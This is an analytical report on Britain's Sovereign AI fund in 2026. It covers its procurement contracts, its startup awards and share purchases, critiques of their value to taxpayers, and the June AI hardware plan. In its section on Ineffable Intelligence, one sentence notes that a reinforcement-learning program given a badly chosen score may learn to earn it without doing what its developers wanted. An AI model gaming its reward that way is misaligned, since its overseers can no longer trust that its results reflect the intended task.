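Sovereign AI's procurement scheme removes some of these obstacles. It has no minimum requirements for turnover, assets or cash, and it can pay partly in advance if a company would otherwise struggle to take part. Companies keep the intellectual property they create and can sell the product elsewhere. In *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), Sovereign AI gives a range of £250,000 to £10 million per contract and expects most to be around £1 million to £3 million.

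The scheme's budget has grown quickly. A notice asking suppliers for their views by 16 May valued it at £80 million, according to Stotles' *Request for Information*. On 31 August John Healey, by then Chancellor, launched the scheme with £100 million at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. The budget later rose to £180 million, enough for 60 to 180 contracts of the usual size.

The UK government began with four competitions, each with a public body that had a problem to solve:

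- The Department of Health and Social Care wanted AI that would make the NHS more productive, for example by automating routine work or coordinating patients' care.
- The Ministry of Defence wanted to connect AI models to its data and systems. The software also had to work in the field, where connections may fail.
- DBIST and ARIA wanted hardware or software that would get more work out of public supercomputers.
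- The National Cyber Security Centre wanted ways to measure and reduce the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The fund awarded its first two contracts on 2 December, three months after the launch. The defence company Arondite won £3.1 million, and Doubleword won £2 million for 18 months' work on computing efficiency, according to the Cabinet Office. The two contracts account for 2.8% of the scheme's budget. The announcement included no winners from the NHS and AI agent competitions.

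Doubleword will give government departments access to open models running on computers in Britain, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. The project is called His Majesty's Token Service, after tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It will start on the AI Research Resource. It will also help officials compare these models with closed foreign ones on real government work (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). Arondite's software will let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems.

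Both projects would make it easier for departments to switch suppliers in an emergency like the American order against Anthropic in June. £5.1 million is a modest price for that if the projects work.

Both winners already had connections to the government, though. The Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already used Arondite's platform, and Doubleword had received computing time from the fund in April. Two contracts are too few to show whether the scheme can reach startups without such connections. The next round was due to open on 7 December.

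The scheme's contracts also pay companies only to develop and test a product, so a hospital that wanted to use it widely would need separate money and probably another contract. Clifford's advance market commitments would go further by guaranteeing a buyer.

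## The seven companies announced at the launch

Kendall mentioned two direct investments at the launch, but only one of them, Callosum, was among the seven companies on the April list. The other six companies, Prima Mente, Twig Bio, Cosine, Doubleword, Cursive and Odyssey, got time on the national supercomputers.

The government said only that "a number of" these six had signed the five rights of first refusal. Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups* lists all except Twig Bio as signatories. It is a weak source because it also credits Callosum with computing time that the government did not announce. But its list fits the description given by Kendall, who mentioned companies working on Alzheimer's, defence and agents that keep learning.

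| Company | What it is building | Founders | Support in April | Right of first refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that spreads AI work across different models and chips | Danyal Akarca, Jascha Achterberg | Share purchase | None reported |
| Prima Mente | Models for detecting and studying brain diseases | Hannah Madan, Ravi Solanki, Jonathan Wan | Computing time | Reported |
| Twig Bio | A model for designing industrial microbes | Russ Tucker | Computing time | None reported |
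| Cosine | Coding models for defence and regulated industries | Alistair Pullen, Yang Li | Computing time | Reported |
| Doubleword | Software that makes AI models cheaper to run | Meryem Arik, Jamie Dborin, Fergus Finn | Computing time | Reported |
| Cursive | AI agents that learn while in use | Talfan Evans and other former DeepMind staff | Computing time | Reported |
| Odyssey | Models that simulate how the world looks and behaves | Oliver Cameron, Jeff Hawke | Computing time | Reported |

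### How Callosum's software works

Akarca and Achterberg met around 2019 while doing neuroscience PhDs at Cambridge and founded Callosum in 2025, according to Vestbee's *Callosum raises $100M seed round to build heterogeneous AI infrastructure* (2026). The name comes from the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. A brain combines many specialised kinds of cell, while AI companies mostly run one large model on identical GPUs. The founders think this approach wastes money on work that a smaller model or a different chip could do.

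Callosum's software breaks a task into steps and picks a model and a chip for each. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customer emails and wants to know how many ask for a refund, and why. Sending every email to the strongest model, at an assumed penny each, would cost £100. Callosum's software would first sort the emails, for perhaps £1. A small model on a chip built for quick answers would then read the 9,000 straightforward ones at a tenth of a penny each, for £9. The strongest model would read only the 1,000 confusing ones, for £10, bringing the total to £20.

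The saving depends on most of the work being easy. If half the emails were confusing, the bill would be £56. The software also has to judge which emails are hard before a strong model has read them. If it rates hard emails as easy, the answers get worse, and if it rates too many easy emails as hard, the saving disappears. Bertagnoli (2026), a founding engineer at Callosum, said in the conference talk *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* that the company first wrote the rules for this by hand. It later added software that estimates how difficult a step is and predicts which model and chip will suit it. The product depends on these predictions, but Bertagnoli did not say how well they work.

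### The claimed gains in speed and cost

When Callosum announced its first funding in February, it claimed twice the accuracy, seven times the speed and a quarter of the cost on complex tasks (Kahn, 2026, *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads*). The company did not name a test. Bertagnoli's talk was more specific, and DCVC, an American venture firm that has invested in Callosum, described another comparison.

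| Task | Callosum's set-up | Compared with | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks, such as operating a computer (Kahn) | Mixed models and chips | Identical chips | 7 times as fast | 25% |
| Questions about long texts (Bertagnoli) | Mixed models on Cerebras chips | GPT-5.2 | 5 times as fast | 14% |
| Questions about long texts (Bertagnoli) | Mixed models on SambaNova chips | GPT-5.2 | 3 times as fast | 8% |
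| Using websites (Bertagnoli) | GPT-5.2 with a small Qwen model | GPT-5.2 alone | 3 times as fast | 27% |
| Not named (DCVC) | Llama 70B on Cerebras chips | GPT-5 | 5 times as fast | 20% |

All these figures come from Callosum. The long-text results are on OOLONG, a public benchmark in which a model has to collect and add up information scattered through a long document. Models often do this badly even when the document fits into their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. Callosum adapted a method that MIT researchers published in October 2025. In the original method, the document stays in a file, and a model writes small programs to search it and extract the relevant parts. The model passes each part to another copy of itself, which can answer or divide the part again. Callosum's version sends the parts to different models on different chips.

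One OOLONG task cost about $3.75 with GPT-5.2, so Callosum's figures imply about 54 cents on Cerebras chips and 31 cents on SambaNova's. But the talk did not compare accuracy on this benchmark, so the cheaper setups may also be less accurate. A fair test of Callosum's own contribution would also run GPT-5.2 with the MIT method, since some of the gain may come from the searching rather than the mixture of chips.

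The website test shows more clearly where the savings come from. An agent that shops online sometimes must zoom in on a picture before deciding what to click. Preparing the closer view is easy, so Callosum gives that job to a small model. For such steps alone, Bertagnoli reported 11 times the speed at 1/43 of the cost. The whole job became only three times as fast because the difficult decisions still needed the large model. Callosum also reported an 18% higher success rate than a GPT-5.2 system on the shopping tasks, a relative gain like going from 50 successes in 100 attempts to 59.

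The founders have a more general argument too. Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, built a mathematical model meant to cover economies, ecosystems, brains and computers. Each "agent" in it, which could be a worker or an AI model, has a bell-shaped skill curve, centred on what it does best. In the simplest version, the output of a group of agents is

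W = Σᵢ (wᵢ + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ wⱼ)

where wᵢ is agent i's own output across all types of work and Qᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between agents i and j. The researchers then search for the set of skills that best covers a given demand. When the demand is varied, the best group is varied as well, up to a limit set by the demand.

The area under each agent's skill curve is always one, so an agent that can do many things must be worse at each of them. That describes a worker with 40 hours a week reasonably well, but large AI models have often beaten small ones at nearly everything. Artis and colleagues argue in an appendix that even very general models have uneven skills. A customer, though, cares about how much skill a pound buys, which only tests on real work can show. Akarca told Kahn that the company's work "proves" the big laboratories wrong to bet on one model, but the mathematics only gives a reason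 to expect savings from variety.

### Callosum's funding and progress

Callosum raised $10.25 million in February 2026 in a round led by Plural, a European venture firm whose founders include Ian Hogarth, the first chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Some reports, including DataCentreNews UK's *Callosum raises $10.25m for mixed-chip AI architectures* (2026), listed ARIA, the public research agency, as an investor, but Akarca told Kahn that ARIA had given a grant instead. Bertagnoli put the grant at about 3 million, presumably pounds, towards a British computing cluster with several kinds of chip.

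In August, Callosum announced a seed round of $100 million (£73.5 million). The European venture firm Atomico led it, with "significant participation" from Plural, DCVC and Sovereign AI, according to Tech.eu's *Callosum raises $100M seed round* (2026).

It isn't clear whether the fund bought shares twice. UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to ‘redefine how humanity computes’* calls the August round the fund's first investment, but Kendall said in April that the fund had "already made" one in Callosum. The fund may have bought shares in April and more in August, which would make the August purchase an early follow-on investment. Or the April deal may have been a commitment to a round that closed four months later. According to The Next Web's *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*, Callosum was already reported in May to be discussing a round of up to $100 million, so either is possible.

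The Next Web reported that neither the valuation nor the government's share of the round is public. Without a valuation, outsiders cannot calculate the taxpayer's gain on paper. If the fund paid its usual maximum of £10 million in August, it supplied just under 14% of the money. The round shows that private investors wanted shares in Callosum, but Plural had backed the company before the fund did.

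Callosum now sells access to Cerebras chips through its own service and is working with the South Korean chipmaker Rebellions. Callosum's customers use its software in cybersecurity, finance and office automation, according to AI Engineer's *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (2026). The large cloud companies could offer something similar, but DCVC argues that customers will prefer an independent supplier because the cloud companies want to sell their own models and chips.

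The UK government chose Callosum partly because Britain has a growing group of companies designing new kinds of chip. A new chip is hard to sell if every customer must rewrite its software to try it. A bank that already uses Callosum could send a small part of its work to a British chip to see whether its bill falls, or move work away from a foreign supplier that cut it off. But most of the models and chips in Callosum's published tests are American, so the benefit to British sovereignty depends on good alternatives becoming available.

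### The value of the computing time

Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) puts the six computing awards at over 3 million GPU hours in total, worth an estimated £14 million. The average award is about half a million hours. If the total is close to 3 million hours, the fund valued each hour at more than £4.50. A commercial cloud company would probably charge only £1 to £2 an hour, which would make the awards worth £3 million to £6 million.

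### Prima Mente and Twig Bio: models of biology

Alzheimer's disease begins to change the brain decades before a patient notices symptoms. Prima Mente, founded in 2022, looks for signs of those changes in blood. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the bloodstream, and many carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so it can show whether a fragment came from a neuron or an immune cell.

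The company's model, Pleiades, works much like a language model. Its developers turned DNA letters and methyl tags into tokens and trained it on 1.9 trillion of them to predict the next one. The largest of its three versions has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The developers' 2026 conference paper, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, reports that this version did best on every task and beat models trained on DNA letters alone at tasks such as finding the stretches of DNA that control genes.

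Those tests concern biology. On diagnosis, the trade magazine GEN reported that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with blood protein measurements. GEN did not separate missed cases from false alarms. The difference matters because a test that wrongly alarmed one healthy person in ten would be of little use for screening the public.

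The Alzheimer's work also used very few patients. Prima Mente trained its detector on blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, examined Pleiades in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It found that the detector depended mostly on the length of the DNA fragments, not on methyl tags as Goodfire had expected. Earlier research had not linked fragment length to Alzheimer's.

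Goodfire then built a much simpler test from 11 measures of fragment length and tried it on 25 other people. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so given one patient and one healthy person, it would rate the patient as more likely to be ill 78% of the time. With so few people, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.95. Adding methyl tags and estimates of which cells the fragments came from raised the score to 0.84. These results are for Goodfire's test, not Pleiades, but they show how uncertain results from a small group can be. Goodfire also warned that fragment length might reflect how the laboratories collected the samples rather than the disease.

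Prima Mente is testing Pleiades in a study at 15 British sites, which should produce better evidence. By June it was using its hours on Isambard-AI to develop Pleiades 2, which combines five kinds of biological data, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. The company wants to go from 7 billion parameters to more than 100 billion, according to *Scaling Pleiades*, a customer story from the cloud company Nebius. A larger model won't solve the shortage of patients, however. Prima Mente rents 32 GPUs from Nebius, which provide about 280,000 GPU hours if they run all year, so an average award from the fund would add the equivalent of nearly two years of their use.

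The government chose Prima Mente because it considers Britain strong in both AI and life sciences, and because it expected the award to keep more of the company's work on British machines. Prima Mente already works with Oxford, Imperial College London and Edinburgh, but also has staff in San Francisco and Dubai.

Twig Bio uses AI to redesign microbes to make useful ingredients, which could replace chemicals from oil or scarce plants. Engineers do this by changing a microbe's genes, but they rarely know in advance which combination of changes will raise production. Choosing three changes from 1,000 possible ones gives about 166 million combinations, more than any laboratory can test.

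Twig's model, CANOPY, is meant to predict which combinations are worth trying. Twig trains it on results from an automated laboratory that builds and tests microbes. Tucker said the computing time would let the company move beyond "incremental strain engineering", or small improvements to one microbe at a time, and make more ingredients worth producing this way. In April the government described CANOPY as a prototype on its way to industrial use and said it was supporting the project because of Britain's expertise in synthetic biology. The important test will be in the factory, because a microbe that does well in a small dish may produce much less in a large tank.

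### Cosine and Doubleword: AI on the customer's own computers

Cosine sells coding AI to customers who cannot send their code to outside servers. Pullen and Li founded it in 2022. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that it had raised $8 million by April 2026 from investors including Lakestar and SOMA Capital. It had also been through the American startup programme Y Combinator. Its software can run on machines with no internet connection and handles more than 38 programming languages, including old ones such as COBOL, Fortran and Ada that banks and weapons systems still use.

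Pullen told Tarre that popular American coding tools were "legally off the table" for many of these customers. Cosine says it works with British defence contractors, including some involved in the nuclear deterrent, but doesn't name them. It also claims its models have beaten those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek on independent coding benchmarks for two years running. Tarre's report doesn't identify the benchmarks. Even without that lead, Cosine could win work from customers who can't legally use its rivals' tools.

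Cosine received 500,000 GPU hours and gave the fund an option to take part in its next funding round. By June it was using the hours to train a large "mixture of experts" model, which is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, making it cheaper to run. Pullen told NVIDIA that Cosine already had the people and the data but had "never had" so much computing power. His statement is good evidence that the award made a difference, although a company that has just received free computing time has a strong incentive to express gratitude publicly.

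The model is Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine is developing with BT, several banks and BAE Systems. Cosine's GPU hours are about 18% of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3, a mixture-of-experts model from 2024. Cosine may therefore have to build something smaller, find more computing power, or start from an existing open model. Starting from an open model would be sensible, but Britain would probably depend on a foreign developer for later versions.

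Doubleword works on reducing the cost of inference, and two of its results on Isambard-AI address common sources of waste. The first is slow loading of models onto GPUs, which forces companies to keep models loaded on expensive chips even when nobody is using them. Doubleword reported loading models 70 times faster.

The second concerns memory. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text to avoid recalculating them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every word and can fill a GPU's memory during long tasks. Doubleword reported compressing it to a quarter of its size without losing any information. A GPU that could hold the caches of 10 long conversations could then hold 40.

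Doubleword says its service costs 90% to 95% less than those of other leading providers. Nvidia, which supplies the chips Doubleword uses, published these figures on its blog without naming the other providers. The government contract that Doubleword won on 2 December 2026 has a more modest goal of halving the cost of each unit of output. It will be a better test, because officials will see what they pay. Since April, Doubleword has gone from receiving free computing time to selling the state a service, as the fund hoped its companies would.

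### Cursive and Odyssey: other ways to build AI

Cursive wants to build AI agents that improve as people use them. Most AI models stop learning when their training ends, so an assistant that works out how a company's accounts are organised one day may have to do it again the next, unless somebody has saved its notes. Evans and the other founders came from DeepMind, where they had worked on some of Google's most advanced systems.

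In June Cursive was using Isambard-AI to develop models with a built-in memory and much larger context windows. It had also adopted Megatron-LM, Nvidia software for training one model across many GPUs. The UK government called this kind of learning one of the most important frontiers in AI research and said only a handful of laboratories were working on it. Banks and public bodies that bought such an agent would have to keep testing it, because the agent they approved in March might behave differently by June.

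Odyssey builds world models, which learn from images and sound as well as words to predict what will happen next in a scene. Given a view of a street and an instruction to turn left, a good world model would generate what a driver would see after the turn. A robot could practise in such a simulation thousands of times without breaking anything. But the simulation has to get details right, because a robot that has learned to grip a simulated cup may drop a real one if the simulated cup's weight was wrong.

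The government thought world models could be useful in defence and self-driving vehicles, and public support would matter most at an early stage. Cameron and Hawke are British, but the company also operates in California, so this award is harder to justify as support for a British firm than most of the other awards.

### What the fund looked for

The six computing awards came from an open competition, according to the UK government. The seven companies cover much of the fund's published list of priorities. Callosum and Doubleword work on computing infrastructure, while Cosine, Cursive and Odyssey work on new models. Prima Mente works on health, and Twig Bio works on both science and manufacturing. Defence was the main reason for choosing Cosine and one reason for choosing Odyssey, although it was not one of the five priority sectors.

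None of the seven companies works mainly on AI trust, safety and assurance, although Doubleword's software helps customers audit the models they use and Cosine sells security. This is surprising, because the fund had pointed to the AI Security Institute as a British strength. There may have been few suitable applicants, or companies that test AI systems may need less computing time than those that train them. The list also had no chip designers, perhaps because free GPU hours are of limited use to a company whose main expense is making a new chip.

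At least two of the seven had already attracted well-known private investors. Plural had invested in Callosum before the fund did, and Cosine had backing from Lakestar and Y Combinator. This suggests the companies are good, but it weakens the case that they needed state support. That case is stronger for Cosine, which had raised only $8 million in four years and couldn't easily have paid for half a million GPU hours. Callosum raised $100 million in a round that included three private venture firms, so it could probably have found the money without the fund.

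## April to July 2026: joining much larger private funding rounds

The fund next invested in Ineffable Intelligence, Isomorphic Labs and CuspAI, whose need for public money was even less obvious than Callosum's. The three companies raised a total of $3.65 billion (about £2.7 billion) in the rounds that Sovereign AI joined, more than five times the fund's original budget.

### Ineffable Intelligence: learning from experience

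Most leading AI models begin by learning to predict text that people have written. David Silver founded Ineffable to build a "superlearner", his term for an AI that would discover knowledge through its own experience. According to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), the company describes its mission as making "first contact with superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

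Silver led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score, and adjusts itself to do more of what scored well. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first trained on human games and then improved by playing against itself. A later program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and became even stronger. AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics, where software can check whether a proof is correct.

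Games and proofs suit reinforcement learning because it is quick to check whether an attempt has succeeded. A new medicine can take years to test. A simulation would be quick enough for millions of attempts, but it might not match what happens in a patient. If developers choose the score badly, the program may also learn to earn it without doing what they wanted. Ineffable will have to deal with these problems for its methods to produce the breakthroughs in science, medicine and engineering that the UK government hopes for.

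The company announced its $1.1 billion seed round, the largest in European history, on 27 April 2026. The American venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led it at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion. Google, Nvidia, Index Ventures, EQT and DST Global also invested. Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million, according to Quartz (2026). The British Business Bank invested $20 million alongside Sovereign AI.

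Josephine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, said very few founders could credibly attempt what Silver was attempting. She did not want such founders ever to have to choose between their ambition and their home country. The bank gave a similar reason, saying it wanted strategically important businesses to grow and stay in Britain.

### Isomorphic Labs: designing drugs

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic in 2021 as a spinout from DeepMind, which he still runs. Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist see where a drug might attach, but a useful drug must also bind strongly, avoid affecting other proteins and last long enough in the body to work. Isomorphic has combined several of its own AI models into a "drug design engine" that goes beyond AlphaFold, according to the UK government's *Government’s Sovereign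 AI invests in British-founded AI company*.

On 12 May Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $2.1 billion Series B, led by the American firm Thrive Capital. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its venture arm GV invested again. The new investors were Sovereign AI, Abu Dhabi's MGX, Singapore's state investor Temasek, and CapitalG, another Alphabet fund. Isomorphic didn't publish a valuation.

Isomorphic Labs already had contracts with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis, but none of its drugs had reached patients. Pratty (2026), in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*, reported that Hassabis had told Bloomberg in 2025 to expect clinical trials by the end of that year. He later said he had meant pre-clinical trials, which come before tests on people, and Isomorphic had started those.

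Kendall justified the investment by saying that Isomorphic might cut years from drug development. Kant called the company one of the most consequential in the world and said it deserved "a country willing to match" its ambition. Neither explained what the fund's money would allow Isomorphic to do that other investors' money would not.

### CuspAI: searching for new materials

CuspAI, based in Cambridge, describes its product as a search engine for materials that don't exist yet. A customer specifies the properties it needs, such as efficient carbon dioxide capture, and an AI model proposes structures that might have them. The company's platform, MIRA, then simulates the candidates, plans how to make them and coordinates laboratory tests, according to Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round*.

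Kleiner Perkins, an American venture firm that co-led the round, gives an example of CuspAI's work. The Finnish chemicals company Kemira wanted materials that remove PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", from drinking water. CuspAI started with roughly 300 trillion possible structures and within months narrowed them to 20 designs, which are now in development. The value of this work depends on whether one of the 20 works in a water plant at a price Kemira can charge, not on how many structures were ruled out, since any filter can discard trillions.

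Chad Edwards, a Welsh chemist, and Max Welling, a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, founded CuspAI in 2024. By September 2025 it had raised $100 million at a valuation of $520 million, a figure that Fortune (2025) attributed to one source familiar with the deal. On 20 July 2026 it announced a further $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion. The venture firm NEA led the round with Kleiner Perkins, and Jeff Bezos's family office made a large investment.

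The other new investors included Invest-NL, which invests for the Dutch state, as well as Lux Capital and AMD's venture arm, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026). Phoenix Court, the former firm of Sovereign AI's managing partner Suzanne Ashman, was among the existing shareholders that took part, according to Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026).

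Sovereign AI said it invested because CuspAI had strong science and founders and was working on a problem of great economic importance. Kant added that companies like CuspAI should be able to grow "not despite being in the UK, but because of it".

### What a typical cheque would buy

The government's claim that the size of each investment is commercially sensitive has some merit. Founders could use what the fund paid elsewhere in their own negotiations, and publishing both the amount invested and the stake it bought would reveal a valuation that a company such as Isomorphic wants to keep private. But Ineffable's valuation was already public, and the British Business Bank, which is also state-owned, published the amount it invested in the same round.

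Outsiders can still estimate what a typical investment would buy. As an illustration, the table assumes that the fund put £10 million (about $13.6 million), the top of its usual range, into each company. The actual amounts may differ.

| Company | Size of round | Valuation | £10 million as a share of the round | £10 million as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 1.2% | 0.3% |
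| Isomorphic Labs | $2.1 billion | Not published | 0.6% | Unknown |
| CuspAI | $450 million | $2.6 billion | 3.0% | 0.5% |

A £1 million investment, the smallest in the range, would buy a tenth as much. On the reported figures, Nvidia invested at least 18 times as much in Ineffable as Sovereign AI would have with £10 million.

For a fund that writes small cheques, the timing of an investment matters as much as its size. At CuspAI's September 2025 valuation, set before the Sovereign AI fund opened, the same £10 million would have bought about 2.6% of the company. New shares sold in the July round would have diluted that to about 2.2%, still four times the stake that £10 million bought in July.

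A high starting price also limits how much one success can make up for failures elsewhere. Suppose the fund's £10 million stake in CuspAI had to return £500 million, enough to cover the fund's original budget. The shares would have to rise fiftyfold, so CuspAI would have to be worth $130 billion even if it never issued another share. If it sold a fifth of itself in each of two more rounds, it would have to be worth about $200 billion, well above Arm's value in October 2025. Tarn, the imaginary startup with a seed valuation of £10 million, would need to be worth only £500 million to produce the same gain, before any dilution. A £10 million investment in CuspAI could still make a good profit, but it is very unlikely to pay for the rest of the portfolio.

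### Would the companies have raised the money anyway?

These rounds would almost certainly have gone ahead without Sovereign AI. Private investors had already put $600 million into Isomorphic in 2025, and the Financial Times had reported earlier in 2026 that CuspAI was discussing a round at a $2.6 billion valuation (cited in Coulter, 2026, *CuspAI lands $450m round to accelerate AI materials discovery*). If Sovereign AI had stayed out, another investor would probably have taken its place, or Ineffable would have raised about 1% less. The earlier research found the best results where the state supplied a moderate share of a company's venture money. A share this small probably has neither the benefits nor the harms that those studies measured.

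Critics therefore ask why taxpayers were involved at all. The Stack made the complaint about Isomorphic in its headline, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*. The objection to the deal's stage is weak, since "growth" can cover a Series B. But the government strengthened it by describing the fund, in a press release the same day, as a bet on early-stage companies "starting out here in the UK", when Isomorphic was nearly five years old and belonged to one of the world's richest corporate groups.

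Gregory Mostyn, who runs the British startup Wexler, told UKTN (2026) that Britain already had plenty of early-stage capital but lacked investors for rounds of $500 million or more, so companies had to go to America. His point is a problem for the fund, which joined two rounds of that size but could not have led either. A commentary in 150sec called Sovereign AI a "vanity investment fund" that let the government look friendly to innovation, but said the offer of computing power could make a real difference.

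Another complaint is that the fund duplicates other state investors. Ed Vaizey, a former digital minister, praised the fund in Sifted but pointed out that the British Business Bank and the innovation agency Innovate UK also put public money into startups. The bank and the fund both invested in the same Ineffable round. The bank's usual direct investment is larger than the fund's, so it is hard to see what the fund's money added.

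If the fund spent £10 million on each of the three companies, it used about 14% of the £218 million probably set aside for shares. The same £30 million could have paid for six first investments of £5 million in companies with fewer funding offers.

In his interview with Anglofuturism, Wise saw some truth in the criticisms that the state should stay out and that £500 million is far too little. He noted that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion in one round, and that no British institution could have supplied that much.

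### The case for joining

One defence is that other investors can take government backing as evidence that a company is good. Travers Smith makes this argument about government contracts, and DSIT hoped that buying early would "de-risk investment for the wider market", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). A contract shows that somebody finds the product useful, but a small government shareholding gives investors very little information about a company that Sequoia, Google and Nvidia have already backed.

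The signal may work better in the other direction, because a new government fund has to persuade founders that it is a serious investor, and appearing beside Sequoia helps. Michael Gaffney, the fund's spokesperson, told EMEA Finance that it had to "look and feel more like the market" to keep its promises to the industry. If the three deals help the fund win places in small, competitive seed rounds, that access could be worth more than the stakes themselves, but the fund would need to show that the deals had helped.

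Kant's argument about keeping companies in Britain is more important, but a 0.5% stake gives the state almost no power over where a company operates. CuspAI planned to use its new money to expand in the United States and Asia as well as Europe, and had hired John Giannandrea, a former Apple and Google executive, to help set up its American operations. Invest-NL also invested, and if the Dutch and British governments both hope that a small investment will bring them CuspAI's next laboratory, at least one of them will not get it.

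The government has announced no binding commitments in return for any of the three investments, such as a minimum number of British jobs or a promise to keep the headquarters in London or Cambridge. It said in May that all the companies the fund supports have a "meaningful presence" in Britain, but that statement doesn't oblige them to keep one. The contracts are private and may contain conditions, but Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises that the fund matches private investors' terms, which makes such conditions unlikely. The state has stronger powers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which allows ministers to block a takeover that threatens national security whether or not the government owns shares.

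The fund also offered Ineffable and Isomorphic supercomputer time and help with visas, but these matter much less to companies this rich. If Ineffable spent a tenth of its $1.1 billion on GPUs at £2 an hour, it would get about 40 million hours, 40 times the most that the fund gives one company. Giving Ineffable free hours would also leave fewer for startups that cannot pay. Isomorphic would have a better reason to want the state as a shareholder if the fund offered help that money cannot easily buy, such as working with the NHS on clinical trials, but Sovereign AI (2026) named only supercomputers and visas among the "levers" it would bring.

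The remaining argument for investing is the chance of a profit, which doesn't depend on the fund changing anything. Wise regrets that Canadian, Danish and American savers have shared in the success of British startups while few Britons have. Years ago, pension funds for coal miners and supermarket workers put 1% or 2% of their money into one of his early funds, which backed Revolut and Depop. He says the members ended up thousands of pounds better off. Taxpayers could gain in the same way from Ineffable or CuspAI. This is a fair reason to buy the shares if the price is right, but it would also justify buying shares in any promising company, British or not. Even a tenfold profit of £100 million on a £10 million stake would come to less than £3 for each of Britain's income-tax payers.

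Better evidence could settle much of this. The investment committee's papers would show what it expected each deal to change, and whether the round was already full when the fund joined. Researchers could compare the companies' hiring and laboratory plans from before the investment with what they do over the next few years. Records of the companies' use of GPU hours and visas would show whether they wanted the state's help or only accepted its money. It would be especially useful to know whether any of them turned down a private investor to make room for Sovereign AI, because a company with plenty of offers would do that only if it valued something besides the money.

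## June to December 2026: a new government, a larger fund, and investments in chips and defence

In June the government published a plan for the chip industry. In July Britain got a new prime minister, who abolished the department that had set up the fund. By mid-November the fund, whose April list had included no chip designers, had bought shares in two British ones, OLIX and Fractile.

### The June plan for chips and supercomputers

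In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) announced a strategy for "sovereign compute capability". It included buying about £400 million of specialist AI chips and expanding a laboratory that tests new computing systems. Both measures are also in DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which Kendall launched on 8 June, so the strategy and the plan are evidently one package. The £400 million is part of the plan's largest item, a £750 million supercomputer.

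| Part of the plan | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million | A machine with several kinds of chip, due in 2030 |
| Venture fund run by Playground Global | Up to £150 million | British Business Bank money for chip companies |
| Hardware innovation | £120 million | Prototypes, research grants and the test laboratory |
| Skills | £80 million | Student bursaries, doctoral training and school visits |
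| Hardware security | £18 million | Research into chips that are harder to hack |

These add up to £1.118 billion, which matches the advertised "over £1.1 billion" without the Sovereign AI fund's £500 million. The department also told Raconteur, for its article *UK AI growth funding*, that the plan would run alongside the fund. The government had already promised £100 million of the chip purchases, and only £45 million of the skills money was new, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

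The plan is meant to help a chip company from its first design to its first large customer. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary startup, designs a chip for running AI models. A grant helps it build a prototype. The Scaling Inference Lab, which the research agency ARIA set up, then tests the prototype on real AI work, and Tarn can show the results to investors. Sovereign AI buys shares in Tarn, and the government buys finished chips for the national supercomputer.

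That last step uses an advance market commitment, as Clifford had proposed in 2025. The government sets a technical standard beforehand and promises to buy chips that meet it, so Tarn can raise money from investors who know it will have a customer if the chip works. The plan set aside £150 million for the first purchase, of inference chips, and £250 million for later ones.

DSIT said the fund was "prioritising compute" and would work with ARIA and the laboratory to find chips for the public supercomputers. The plan gave the fund no extra money for this but doubled the computing time for the fund's companies.

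Playground Global, which will run the new venture fund, is a Silicon Valley firm whose partners include Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel. The British Business Bank's commitment, which is subject to final checks and negotiations, would be its largest ever to a single fund. Gelsinger knows the chip industry far better than most British investors do, and Playground promised to open an office in London or elsewhere in Britain, its first outside the United States. Still, an American investor is an odd choice to help keep British chip companies from moving to America.

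The plan also leaves Britain dependent on foreign factories. DSIT acknowledged that only a few places make the most advanced chips, and that small companies struggle to get access to them. It did not try to reproduce the whole supply chain in Britain. A successful British design could reduce the country's reliance on Nvidia, but a blockade of Taiwan could still stop production.

### Which department owns the fund

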